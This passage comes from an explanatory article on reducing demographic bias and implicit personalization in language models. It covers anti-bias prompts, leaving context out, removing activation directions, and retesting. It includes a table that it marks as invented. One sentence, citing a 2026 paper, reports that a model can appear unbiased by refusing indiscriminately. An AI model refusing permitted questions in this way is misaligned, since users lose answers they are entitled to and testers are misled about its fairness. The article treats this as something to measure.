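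Other studies suggest that instructions are not a reliable fix. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which covers traits including age, nationality and religion, reports that no prompting method consistently stopped models' existing biases from carrying over. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring decisions, so their results concern third-person bias. Simple anti-bias prompts that had worked in earlier, controlled tests failed when the tests included realistic details such as a company's name and culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups.

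### Changing what the model uses

If an unrelated chat causes the gap, a developer can leave that chat out of the prompt. This removes the effect completely, but the model also loses context that the user may want it to have. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) argues that models apply personal information too readily when they have to decide whether it is relevant while writing the answer. The paper's more selective method has the model decide whether the information applies before it answers.

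Developers can also edit a model's internal activity. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) generated pairs of chats that followed the same scenario, but only one chat in each pair included cues such as teenage slang or playground games. Each chat ended with a request for five film recommendations. The larger the difference in internal activity between the two chats, the more the recommendations tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

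They averaged these differences to find the direction in the model's activity that corresponded to a cue, then removed it as the model answered. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the change in recommendations by up to nine times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. On Mistral, the instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. Removing the direction lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 points.

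The edit often affected more than the targeted trait. In 18 tests where the chat contained cues for two traits, it significantly reduced content associated with the targeted trait in seven. It left the other trait's content unchanged in only three of those seven. On Qwen3-8B, removing the direction for race also reduced age-related recommendations. Yan and colleagues warn that removing the direction for age could remove suitable film recommendations for children along with the stereotypes. Their cues also change what the chat is about, so the edit may be removing a topic rather than an inference about the user.

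Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2025 study had mixed results with a similar method. Steering a model towards the identity a user had stated worked well, but steering it towards "no information" about the user mostly failed, and the answers often mentioned the stereotyped group even more. This is a serious limitation here because most users in real chats haven't stated their age, religion or origin.

### Retesting after a fix

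A retest should include new questions and chats from different users as well as the original ones, because a developer may have tuned the fix to the original test. It should compare the size of the gaps before and after the fix, not only the number of significant results. The tester should also compare each group's answers with answers to prompts that reveal nothing about the user. Otherwise, they could miss an over-correction that shifts every group's answers by a similar amount.

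The retest has to include every axis, not just the one the developer wanted to fix. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) covers four bias-reduction methods and ten models, and reports that reducing one type of bias (religion, race, gender or profession) often made another worse.

Testers should count refusals separately. *I CAN Debias* (2026) points out that a model can look unbiased because it has learned to refuse indiscriminately. The test should therefore include questions that the model ought to answer and that have known correct answers.

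The retest also needs questions that call for tailoring, such as requests for halal recipes, to check that the fix hasn't removed it.

Here are invented results for a system prompt that tells a chatbot to disregard the user's religion:

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between religious groups in advice to see a doctor | 4 points | 1 point |
| Largest gap between age groups in the same advice | 2 points | 2 points |
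| Correct answers to factual questions | 92% | 92% |
| Refusals | 1% | 1% |
| Suitable recipes when the user asks for halal food | 98% | 71% |

The prompt has nearly closed the gap it targeted, without widening the gap by age or causing refusals. But more than a quarter of users who ask for halal food now get unsuitable recipes. The developer could tell the model to disregard religion unless the user asks it to consider religion, then run all five checks again.
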